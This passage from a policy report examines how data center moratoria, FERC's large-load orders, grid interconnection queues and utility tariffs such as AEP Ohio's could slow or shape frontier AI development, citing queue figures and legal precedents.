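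However, a developer can only do this once. At the rate the largest sites have been growing, even giving up all its users would gain it less than a year's growth, and it would lose the revenue that pays for its research.

Developers can also get more out of a model without training a larger one. They can write better software around it, give it better instructions and documents, or redesign websites and databases so that they are easier for AI systems to use. Much of this work is writing text and ordinary code, which power regulations cannot restrict.

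Suppose, for example, that a model solves a type of task half the time and that checking software can reliably recognize a correct answer. If the model's attempts are independent, two attempts raise the success rate to 75% for at most twice the cost.

These methods still take computing power to test, and systems that make many attempts or run many copies of a model can use a great deal more for inference. The gains may also flatten out after the easiest improvements. A freeze on data centers would leave plenty of room for AI to become more useful, but it could delay any ability that appears only in much larger models. People disagree about how much of the danger comes from such abilities.

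### Catching ordinary computing

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill covers sites that companies use to develop or run AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 MW with certain technical features, such as densely packed servers. Asterisk points out that ordinary cloud and business data centers can have these features too. AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and the rest included banking, shopping and video. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) warns that overly broad long-term bans could threaten the digital economy.

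Supporters can answer this by raising the threshold. Twenty megawatts is slightly less than the cluster that trained GPT-4 drew, and about a fiftieth of what New Carlisle has. A limit of several hundred megawatts would exempt most ordinary data centers and still cover the largest AI sites. But developers could then build several sites just below the limit and link them, and the rule would still cover a huge campus that only runs trained models for users.

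### What to do with the time

A pause also needs a purpose. Asterisk raises the question of what Congress would do with the extra time, and proposes mandatory evaluations of frontier models and whistleblower protections, neither of which requires a moratorium. Brookings says local governments should use any pause to collect data, negotiate benefits for residents and open the projects to public scrutiny. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" that wouldn't give the public control over how AI develops.

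A badly designed pause could also make things worse. Competitors might use it to catch up. If factories kept making chips while developers waited for electricity, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in computing power. AI safety researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. The danger is smaller if developers sell the chips to someone who can use them immediately, but then the pause has mostly moved the computation elsewhere.

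The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill offers an answer to Asterisk's question. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed other laws, including one for government review of AI products before release. This would put pressure on Congress to write the safety rules that critics say are missing. The long list of required laws is a weakness. It also includes protection against higher electricity bills and requirements for union labor, so a Congress that agreed on AI safety could still be stuck over labor law.

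The political effects are harder to predict. Masley fears that a politician who bans data centers will look tough on AI, and that voters will then see less need for rules on the models themselves. He also thinks most opponents of data centers worry about local costs and the environment, not about dangerous AI. *why not take the ai fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests working with them anyway. Its author doesn't consider a moratorium good policy but could tolerate parts of one if that strengthened the opposition to AI.

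The November 2026 elections made such an alliance more valuable but didn't show what it would support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll can't show whether these voters want rules for AI models or just fewer data centers nearby.

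### What an energy regulator may consider

None of this matters much if energy regulators can't lawfully act on concerns about AI. FERC's powers come from the Federal Power Act, which requires rates and terms of service to be just and reasonable and forbids undue discrimination between customers. The act also refers to the "public interest", which might seem to cover the danger of a powerful AI model.

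The Supreme Court read "public interest" narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked the commission, FERC's predecessor, to prohibit job discrimination at the companies it regulated. The Court held that it had no such power, because "public interest" referred to the purposes of the energy laws, mainly plentiful supplies at reasonable rates. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected those purposes. For example, it could keep the cost of illegal practices out of customers' bills.

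By the same reasoning, FERC almost certainly couldn't deny transmission service to a cluster on the grounds that its models might help someone build a weapon. It might have a stronger basis for refusing if the danger were to the grid itself. A data center whose AI systems could interfere with grid controls would be a reliability problem, and FERC already approves mandatory cybersecurity standards for the power system.

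Two recent decisions suggest that FERC applies its usual tests strictly. PJM wanted to be able to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation before other customers in a shortage. FERC rejected that plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM was trying to prevent blackouts, which is clearly an energy matter. A plan to restrict frontier developers because of their models would be much harder to defend.

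The other decision concerned a special purchase of new generating capacity. PJM wanted utilities and other electricity suppliers to post $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt they committed to buy. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), FERC preliminarily found that PJM hadn't justified the figure. A grid operator would find it even harder to justify a megawatt limit based on the risk from an AI model.

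States have more room to act. FERC's June 2026 orders on large loads leave retail service, siting and rates to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the Trump administration had wanted FERC to go further. After the October decision, FERC commissioner David Rosner said that state regulators should decide which customers lose power first in an emergency (quoted in Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

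A state utility commission has only the powers its legislature has given it, and these usually concern safe, reliable service at reasonable rates. Utilities have a duty to serve, but a commission may have good reasons to let one delay connecting a cluster, such as a lack of capacity or the developer's poor credit. If the commission refused service because of what a model might do, it would probably lose in court unless a statute gave it that power. It could try to hide its motive by claiming a lack of capacity, but it would need evidence for the claim.

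A legislature could solve the problem by writing AI conditions into law. The simplest version would work like building inspections. A separate AI safety authority would examine the developer and issue a certificate. Before supplying power to the site, the utility would check only that the certificate existed, so its engineers would not have to evaluate AI models.

Getting data centers to disclose some of what they do may not require a new law. A grid operator has to know how much of a site's demand it could interrupt in a shortage. That can depend on whether the site trains models or answers users' requests, so the operator could have an energy reason to ask. An AI safety agency would also want to know, but the grid operator might need legal permission to share the answer.

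### What federal preemption would leave to the states

Congress could use an electricity law to preempt, or override, state law. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill that would give FERC "sole authority" to approve what certain utilities charge data centers above 50 MW. The bill's sponsor says Washington wouldn't set the rates, but the text goes further than that. States would lose one way to make large clusters more expensive, though they could still control zoning and most environmental permits.

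An AI law could have a different effect. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill, so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. States could then add their own requirements. If Congress instead reserved AI safety for the federal government, whether a state moratorium survived might depend on the reason the state gave for it.

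Something similar happened with nuclear power. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Under federal law, only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a ban based on safety would have been invalid. California said its reason was economic, because plants with nowhere to send their waste could become unreliable and expensive. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted that reason and upheld the ban without investigating the legislators' actual motives.

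A state pause meant to protect electricity bills might survive a federal AI safety law that would override an identical pause meant to prevent dangerous AI. Legislators who wanted to slow AI would then have a reason to talk only about electricity costs and blackouts. That might protect the pause in court, but it would make it harder to attach conditions about AI.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* offers model wording to prevent such conflicts. The wording would stop federal agencies from overriding state and local reviews of land use, water and utilities.

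The Trump administration is opening federal land to data centers, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet American Journal News. TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands* describes a Democratic bill that would block many such projects unless Congress approved them, and reports that developers are already working on Army-controlled land in Texas and Utah. But a campus on federal land still needs electricity, so a state may keep some influence if the power comes from a local utility.

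### The facts in dispute

People who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about energy rules, because they expect different answers to these questions:

- How much of the capacity that one place refuses opens somewhere else, and how much later? A refusal that costs a developer six months is a nuisance, but one that costs four years could make it miss a generation of chips.
- How much power can developers generate for themselves? An on-site plant can avoid the grid queue but may still need an air permit and a gas pipeline, so it doesn't always escape the authorities.
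- Do the most dangerous abilities require ever larger training clusters? If developers can reach them with existing sites and better software, a limit on new power will come too late.
- Will frontier training stay at a few huge sites? Energy rules lose much of their force if developers can spread a run over many ordinary data centers without much loss of speed.
- How quickly would foreign developers catch up during an American pause? The answer depends mostly on whether they could get advanced chips.
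- Do pauses lead to better rules? Researchers could check how many of the local moratoria that have already ended left new regulations behind, and whether any of those regulations dealt with AI.

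## How long the grid makes a cluster wait, and what new rules change

An energy rule can delay a cluster only until the developer can connect somewhere else, so the rule's effect depends on how long grid connections take. Data on these waits are much better for power plants than for data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has for years tracked power plants from connection request to operation. Most figures for large loads cover only how many gigawatts developers have requested, which is a poor predictor of how long any developer will wait.

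### The queue for power plants

*The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026), which uses the laboratory's data, reports that about 8,200 power plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect at the end of 2025. All the plants now operating in the United States have a combined capacity of about 1,280 GW. But most projects in the queue will never open. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 76% had been withdrawn and 10% was still waiting.

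The median power plant that opened in 2024 or 2025 did so 5.2 years after its developer requested a grid connection, compared with under two years for plants that opened between 2000 and 2007. These figures include construction time and exclude abandoned projects, so they don't isolate the delay caused by the grid. Still, a developer whose cluster depends on a new grid-connected plant can expect to wait about five years.

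PJM accepted 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW into the first cycle of its reformed study process, Power Magazine reports. In Texas the figure was 452 GW in May 2026, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

### The queue for large loads

Requests from large loads have grown much faster, above all in Texas:

| Date | Large-load requests to ERCOT |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
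| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| Late May 2026 | 438 GW |
| August 2026 | more than 474 GW |

The two oldest figures come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the newest comes from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Data centers made up about 90% of the August total. That is more than six times the 65 GW of data centers that Cleanview counts in operation nationwide. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW. The chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of this load won't come.

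In September, ERCOT sorted projects for its first group study. It provisionally placed 66.4 GW in a top tier, put 127.9 GW in a second tier and excluded 302.2 GW, or 61% of the total. The excluded share only approximates the share of speculative requests, because a serious developer may have been excluded over an unfinished earlier study, and some of the accepted projects may never find a customer. The sorting covered fewer than half as many projects as the August queue but slightly more capacity, so the two counts evidently follow different rules.

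lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides, gives 9.0 GW approved to energize by March 2026 and 3.9 GW in operation. It compares the 3.9 GW with the whole queue and gets a success rate of 0.9%. That number is misleading because most of the requests were less than a year old. The gap between 9.0 and 3.9 GW is more interesting. Some of it is sites that were still filling up with equipment, but it means that over half of the approved capacity was waiting for something other than ERCOT's permission.

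PJM's main figure is a forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A forecast can't be compared directly with a list of requests. Local forecasts can change quickly. Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had said a year earlier.

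PJM expects its current studies to take two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Equipment and construction add to that wait.

### Why the queues clog

Requesting power costs very little compared with building a cluster. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, a large load pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study, plus another $200,000 if it needs a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 500 MW cluster costs $25 billion, so the full $310,000 is about a thousandth of one percent of the project. FERC concluded that the deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may well deter landowners who hope to sell a site to a cloud company, but they are too small to deter the cloud company itself.

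Developers therefore file in several places and build wherever they get power first. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes developers "spamming" requests across several sites, often without a customer. A developer that wants one 500 MW campus and applies to five utilities adds 2.5 GW to the queues and will eventually withdraw 2 GW of it. Each utility sees only its own request and can't tell whether the developer will build there.

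Serial studies, which take projects one at a time, make this worse because engineers usually assume that every project ahead in the queue will be built. A project that exists only on paper can then use up a power line's spare capacity, and the next applicant has to pay to upgrade the line. If the first project withdraws, the engineers have to redo the later studies.

Suppose that three projects of 300 MW each, called A, B and C, need the same $120 million line and split its cost equally:

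1. Each project owes $40 million. B can afford $50 million at most.
2. A loses its customer and withdraws. The engineers run the study again and find that B and C still need the line, so each now owes $60 million.
3. B withdraws because $60 million is over its limit.
4. The engineers run the study a third time. If C still needs the line, it owes the whole $120 million. If C now fits on the existing line, it owes nothing but has waited through two extra studies.

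If each restudy takes six months, C loses a year without changing its own plans. In the bad case, its cost rises from $133 to $400 per kilowatt. Heidari cites averages of $73 per kilowatt for power plants that were built and $373 for those that withdrew.

Grid operators have for years described chain reactions in which one power plant's withdrawal triggers others, but it is less clear how much of the dropout rate these explain. Heidari found that withdrawals come in bursts in all seven regions studied and argues that chain reactions cause them. A shared deadline or a change in tax policy could also cause a burst, and withdrawals tend to cluster among plants of the same technology, which fits a shared cause at least as well. Projects in the same study group were more likely to withdraw together in four of the seven regions, but only by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. In the paper's simulation,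 the worst chain reactions disappeared when the remaining projects divided the costs in proportion.

### Transformers and breakers

The backlogs that Newkirk and colleagues describe mean that even a developer with a finished study may wait several years for transformers and circuit breakers. How much a faster study helps depends on when the utility orders this equipment. If a transformer takes three years to arrive and the utility waits for the study before ordering, cutting the study from two years to one moves delivery from year five to year four. If the utility orders when the study begins, the transformer arrives in year three either way. Utilities have good reason not to order that early, since they don't yet know what the site needs or whether the customer will stay. Rules that make developers commit money sooner could therefore save time by letting utilities order sooner, even if the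 study takes just as long.

### From one nuclear plant to six regions

The federal dispute began in Pennsylvania, where Amazon had bought a data center campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant. Talen wanted to raise the power it could deliver directly to the campus from 300 to 480 MW. Other utilities objected that the campus would avoid grid fees and leave their customers to cover the fixed costs of transmission. In November 2024 FERC rejected the change on the narrower ground that PJM hadn't shown why this plant needed special terms in its connection agreement. Amazon later restructured its deal with Talen and now pays for delivery like other customers, according to McEntush.

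That left developers without general rules for co-location, or siting a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. FERC opened a case about PJM's rules in February 2025. On December 18, 2025, FERC found the rules unjust and unreasonable because they didn't make clear what service such a site must take or what terms applied. It ordered PJM to write clear rules for co-location and offer new kinds of service for sites that can limit their use of the grid.

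In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting loads of 20 MW or more. He also wanted grid operators to study these loads together with new power plants. PJM (2025) replied that it could run a federal process and that uniform rules would have benefits. But it warned that the added costs and delays would probably undermine Wright's goal of connecting loads quickly, especially if the new work interfered with its studies of power plants.

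FERC didn't write the national rule. On June 18, 2026, it issued six "show cause" orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. Each operator had to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. Holland & Knight list five issues:

- how a large load applies for service and how the operator studies it
- how to keep other customers from paying for upgrades that a large load needs
- what rules apply to co-located loads and on-site generation
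- what service a flexible load can get if it agrees to cut its use
- how to study power plants together with the large loads they serve

FERC's order to PJM left out co-location because the older case already covered it. According to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026), FERC also suggested in its orders that a good process might include studies lasting 60 to 90 days, applications at any time of year, and financial commitments that grow as a project advances.

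The operators had to answer by August 17. Five asked for more time, and FERC allowed up to 90 days. PJM and most of the others filed on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### Why FERC chose regional orders

According to Linklaters, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said one reason for this approach was that the commission could act faster than through a national rulemaking. Commissioner David LaCerte wrote that many commenters on Wright's proposal had asked for flexibility. Regions do differ in how they connect loads. California's grid operator, for example, leaves this to the utilities that own the lines.

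Regional orders may also be easier to defend in court. A national rule for connecting data centers would invite a legal challenge because states regulate retail customers. Wilson and Li argue that FERC reduced that risk by directing its orders only at grid operators it already regulates.

The procedure also gives the operators a reason to cooperate. If an operator files its own proposal under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can accept it as just and reasonable even if other designs might work better. If it doesn't, FERC can find the existing rules unlawful under section 206 and write the replacement itself. LaCerte warned that he was ready to do that.

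The drawback is that the orders cover only six regions, which serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. They exclude Texas's main grid and most of the Southeast, so they don't apply to OpenAI's Abilene site or xAI's data centers in Memphis. Amazon's New Carlisle site is covered because it's on PJM's grid.

### PJM's Fast Energization Process

The grid operator PJM now handles plants and loads separately. New power plants go through up to three full studies in sequence. A utility that gains a large customer can often notify PJM and amend its existing service agreement, and the planning for that load happens elsewhere. PJM may therefore plan more upgrades for a plant and a cluster than they would need if it studied them together. For example, a 400 MW plant and a 500 MW cluster at the same substation need the grid to bring in only 100 MW while both are running. But the plant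 will sometimes be out of service, so the saving is smaller unless the cluster agrees to cut its use at those times.

The proposed replacement, which PJM calls the Fast Energization Process, would combine the two in a 12-month cycle. It would work roughly like this:

1. PJM records every site that uses 50 MW or more in a registry, which fixes how much service the site already has. Any increase above that level needs a study.
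2. Developers of plants and loads apply in the same window. PJM runs two quick rounds of analysis so that they can see what upgrades they might need.
3. Those who want to continue meet stricter tests of readiness and post money earlier than they do now.
4. PJM carries out one full study of the projects that remain.

The registry should make it harder for a site to grow without anyone checking its effect on the grid. The quick rounds should lead developers to drop weak projects before the full study, which would prevent some of the late withdrawals that force restudies. However, a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested, probably largely because plants and loads are studied together. A developer that misses the window must also wait for the next one.

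It will also start late. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, but the new process can't begin until the first cycle of the current one has advanced far enough. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM expects to open the first window in late November 2027. If the 12 months run from that date, a new cluster could get power no earlier than this:

| Step | Earliest date |
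|---|---|
| First application window opens | Late November 2027 |
| Study ends | Late November 2028 |
| Energization if the site needs no upgrades | Around the end of 2028 |
| Energization if equipment and construction take three years | Late 2031 |

If the 12 months begin only when the window closes, the later dates slip by the length of the window. A developer that could start a two-year study in December 2026 would finish it in December 2028, so it would gain nothing by waiting for the new process. The first developers to benefit would be those that apply in late 2027 and get their results in late 2028 instead of late 2029. If EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is right, the largest training run would already need 4 to 16 GW by the time a site with three years of upgrades opened.

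In the same filing, PJM also asks to offer interim service from March 16, 2027, which could help sooner. A cluster that can cut its power use on short notice would be able to draw power before its upgrades are finished.

### What SPP, MISO and Texas do differently

| Grid operator | Large loads covered | How it studies them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 50 MW or more | Together with power plants in a 12-month cycle | Proposed |
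| SPP | 50 MW or more; 10 MW or more on lines of 69 kilovolts or less | Site by site, with up to three extra studies | FERC accepted the rules in January 2026 |
| MISO | FERC suggests 50 MW or more | Reforms spread over several filings | Proposed |
| ERCOT | 75 MW or more | In groups that share the available capacity | State commission approved the rules in June 2026; the first study is on hold |

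SPP is the furthest along. It also has a separate queue for power plants that serve a particular large load and connect no more than two substations away from it. Because such a plant is allowed to serve only that load, SPP can study its effect on the local grid without waiting for the main queue.

SPP's operating rules are awkward for training, though, because a large load may not change its demand by more than 20 MW a minute unless the operator directs otherwise. A training job that needs 300 MW would have to start up over 15 minutes. Bashir and colleagues describe jumps in demand that happen in a second, so the developer would need batteries or some other way to smooth them out.

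MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, has had the fastest data center growth of the six regions. Capacity there has risen by about 43% a year since 2020, according to Wilson and Li. MISO has admitted that its existing rules don't provide a consistent way to evaluate large loads, and it now proposes a public dashboard and standard contracts for recovering upgrade costs. For urgently needed power plants, it has gone back to studying projects one at a time to avoid the restudies that occur within a large group. That can work as long as only a few projects qualify.

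Until this year, utilities in Texas studied each large load individually under a process that the state had made permanent only in May 2025, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). Under the new rules, ERCOT will study many loads together and determine how much power each can have. Projects in the top tier, mostly those with completed studies, count as part of the existing load, and the second tier shares the remaining capacity. ERCOT says it's the first American grid operator to do this for large loads.

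Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, is meant to clear out weak requests before they reach the study. Kern (2026) writes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that applicants must prove they control the site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas and pay for most of the upgrades they need. The disclosure helps, but it doesn't cover a developer's requests in other states, such as Ohio. A draft standard contract would also let ERCOT reassign one customer's unused capacity to another in some cases.

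The first group study, called Batch Zero, hasn't started because of the pause Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT had planned to check whether projects were ready during the study, but must now finish the checks first. That delays every project in the group, though it should mean fewer withdrawals later. ERCOT expects to take applications for the next group in summer 2027.

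### A shorter wait or a new order?

PJM Inside Lines acknowledges that neither power plants nor transmission lines are arriving fast enough, and describes study speed as the part PJM's planners can influence. Faster studies may not shorten the wait, however, if power plants are the bottleneck. For example, if 10 GW of clusters are ready to connect and the region can connect only 2 GW a year as new plants open, the last cluster waits five years whether its study took one year or two.

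A utility in PJM can connect a cluster even when the region is short of power plants, though everyone then faces higher prices and a greater risk of blackouts. New England's operator proposes a stricter rule under which a large load gets firm service only if it brings new supply, so the wait for a connection would include the wait for new generation.

PJM's capacity shortage won't end soon. Its July 2026 capacity auction fell 6.8 GW short of what PJM needs for reliability, a slightly larger shortfall than in the previous auction. A fast track can accept up to 10 power plants a year for two years, each of at least 250 MW and able to open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). If developers fill all 20 places, that would add at least 5 GW, although planners may count less of it toward peak demand. PJM's special purchase of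 new capacity could add up to 6.8 GW, but it is on hold until February 2027, and the new plants would have until the 2032–33 delivery year to start operating, according to National Law Review.

Until the early 2030s, faster studies will probably affect which projects get connected more than how many megawatts get connected. Frontier developers and their cloud partners should pass readiness tests more easily than most applicants, so their clusters could get power sooner even if the region connected no more megawatts in total. Reforms could also raise the total if they speed up new power plants or let flexible clusters use capacity that is idle outside peak hours.

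Better data could show how much the new rules shorten the wait, reorder the queue or move the delay to a later stage. For every large load, someone would need to record the dates of the request, the finished study, the signed agreement, the arrival of the main equipment and energization, along with the megawatts requested and used. Giving each project the same identifier in every region would reveal duplicate requests. If reform shortens the wait, the median time from request to energization should fall while the total capacity connected each year rises. If it only reorders the queue, prepared projects will connect sooner, others will wait longer and the yearly total will barely change. If studies get faster but the time from agreement to energization grows, the delay has moved to equipment, construction or generation.

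FERC wants grid operators to publish how much large load is seeking service and what upgrades it would need. That would help show how large the queues are, but without energization dates it wouldn't show how long anyone waits. In Texas, ERCOT plans to report by December 10 on which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero, which should provide partial evidence sooner.

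## What tariffs charge large loads, and whether the charges deter anyone

Requests for power clog the queues because they cost little to make, and utilities have started to charge more for them. State regulators approved 29 special tariffs for large loads in 2025 and had 77 more pending in 36 states, according to Smart Electric Power Alliance figures reported by the legal news site Mondaq.

A utility may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lines and substations before a data center campus opens, then recover the money through its rates over decades. If the campus never opens, or closes after four years, the utility's other customers usually cover the remaining cost. The new large-load tariffs move much of that risk to the developer.

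### The terms in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023. It wanted time to study about 30 GW of expected demand, according to the law firm Vorys. In July 2025 the state utility commission ordered the company to adopt a data center tariff and lift its moratorium (PUCO 2025). The commission chose the settlement that AEP Ohio had reached with the state's consumer advocate, commission staff, Walmart and others instead of a competing one backed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

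The tariff covers new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. Buildings at one location count together, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a campus into 20 MW pieces. Suppose a developer reserves 500 MW with a four-year ramp, and the charges based on its demand come to $10 per kilowatt a month, a round number chosen for this example. The terms in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* would then work out like this:

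| Term | Rule | Cost for 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Minimum charge | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | $51 million a year after the ramp |
| Contract length | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | About $553 million in minimum charges |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges | About $277 million |
| Exit fee | 36 months of minimum charges | $153 million |

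The minimum charge gives developers a reason to reserve only what they expect to use, because they still pay for 85% of a campus's capacity when it is half empty. The minimum is lower for smaller sites, rising from about 60% at 25 MW to the full 85% at about 117 MW.

A twelve-year contract spans several generations of AI chips, so the developer is betting that the site will still be useful long after the first machines are replaced. Leaving early doesn't save the developer any minimum charges. It can't leave until five years after the ramp ends, when three years of the contract remain, and the exit fee equals three years of minimum charges.

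Collateral protects the utility if the developer runs out of money. A company is exempt if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and its cash exceeds ten times the required collateral, a threshold of about $2.8 billion here. The biggest cloud companies should qualify easily, but few land developers will. A young AI company without such ratings could ask a richer partner to co-sign the contract.

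Developers also sign a separate construction letter that requires them to repay everything the utility has spent on the build-out if they cancel the project or delay it by more than 12 months. A developer that later needs less power may transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but neither company may profit from the transfer, which removes one reason to reserve power speculatively.

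Ohio has since added a rule about energy supply. Customers there can choose their own supplier or take default service from the utility. If a large data center suddenly switched to default service, the utility would have to buy a lot more electricity, perhaps at a bad time, and could pass the cost on to households. In August 2026, PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to require 180 days' notice before a large data center makes this switch, buy its electricity separately and charge it the full cost.

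### How 30 GW of requests became 5.6 GW

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). AEP Ohio then asked which of them would pay for a study, and projects totaling about 13 GW did. When it presented the contracts, developers signed for only 5.642 GW. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Marietta Times, 2026) reports that the company had already signed 12.219 GW before the tariff, so it expects almost 18 GW of data centers to open by 2035.

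The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, says AEP Ohio quoted the 30 GW to the media but never used it to plan the grid. That is a good objection to the claim that the tariff cut expected demand by 80%. But it is consistent with the claim that the tariff removed speculative requests, since the association also believes most of the 30 GW was never going to be built.

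More than half of the requested capacity was withdrawn at the study stage, where a developer had to control the land and pay at most $100,000. That fee wouldn't deter a company with serious plans, but the company would also have known the contract terms that came next, so some serious developers may have left at this stage too. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the tariff could drive projects to other states. A list of the withdrawn projects and where their developers built instead would show how often that happened.

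At least one very large project has gone ahead in Ohio, SB Energy's planned 10 GW campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon. AEP Ohio (2026) announced that SB Energy would pay for the $4.2 billion of transmission lines the campus needs. Charging the cost of an upgrade to the customer that causes it is called direct assignment. The charge is $420 per kilowatt, less than 1% of what 10 GW of computing capacity would cost at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. The federal government backs the project, though, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary developers will respond.

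The tariff probably shortened the wait for the developers that signed, because it ended a moratorium that had lasted over two years. AEP Ohio also now tries to finish load studies within 45 days, or 60 if the regional grid needs upgrades. It is too early to tell whether the campuses will get power sooner.

### Indiana, Wisconsin and Illinois

AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), also owns Indiana Michigan Power, which serves Amazon's New Carlisle campus. *AEP Reports Third-Quarter 2026 Earnings, Expands Capital Plan and Increases Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a second proposed rate cut in Indiana as evidence that large customers can lower other people's bills. In the states where AEP owns power plants as well as wires, it expects contracts with minimum payments to cover, over their lifetime, up to $21 billion of fixed costs that households would otherwise pay. This is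 AEP's own estimate, and it assumes that the customers will stay in business long enough to pay.

In Wisconsin, two affiliated companies drew up the terms for serving a Microsoft campus, including a minimum transmission charge and an early exit fee. Microsoft complained to FERC that it had no part in the negotiations. It argues that large customers could pay twice for the same equipment, that the exit fee would be a windfall for the transmission company, and that the agreements still don't protect other customers. Wisconsin's utility commission considers the agreements better than past practice but not good enough, according to Utility Dive (2026).

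Strict terms also give a utility more power over developers. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood and Commonwealth Edison disagreed over when a security deposit was due. The developer says the utility then canceled a retail service agreement and asked FERC to cancel a transmission agreement. A company with money to spend can lose its place this way, although FERC has heard mainly the developer's side, in its filing.

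Standard contracts would reduce the risk to other customers. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports that the security in individually negotiated agreements often covers the expected cost of serving the customer for ten years, but FERC commissioner Chang has warned that such agreements may not be enough to protect other customers.

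Even a signed contract doesn't prove that a developer will use the power. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that AEP's contracted large loads rose 22% in one quarter to 84 GW, mainly because of the Ohio campus. That is more than Cleanview's total for all the data centers now operating in the country. Some developers may be reserving more than they need because they can afford it. In the 500 MW example, each extra 100 MW would add about $10 million a year in minimum charges, which is cheap if the alternative is rejoining the queue later.

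### What the grid operators proposed in November 2026

State tariffs mostly cover the cost of local service. FERC regulates upgrades to the regional transmission grid, and its June orders told grid operators to keep customers other than large loads from paying for them. According to Holland & Knight, the operators' responses all require large loads to commit more money, but in different ways. FERC has not yet approved these responses.

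SPP would limit how much of a large load's upgrades the whole region pays for:

regional share = the smaller of ($500,000 × megawatts requested) and $25 million

At $500,000 per megawatt, the region would cover up to $500 million of upgrades for a 1 GW campus, but its contribution is capped at $25 million. If the campus needs $300 million of upgrades, the customer owes the remaining $275 million. The cap limits the contribution for any project above 50 MW, so the region's maximum contribution per megawatt falls as campuses grow beyond that size.

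SPP could collect the customer's share over up to 40 years and would hold financial security that declines as the equipment loses value. Spread evenly over 40 years, $275 million is about $7 million a year before financing costs. The limit applies to each delivery point, so a developer might try to claim it more than once by connecting a campus in several places.

MISO proposes standard cost-recovery agreements instead, with security tied to the upgrades a project needs. FERC wanted such agreements to include a minimum financial contribution. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* explains that a large load should help pay for the existing grid as well as its own upgrades. Suppose a customer guarantees $30 million a year, but its campus opens at half size and its normal transmission charges come to only $15 million. It still owes the other $15 million.

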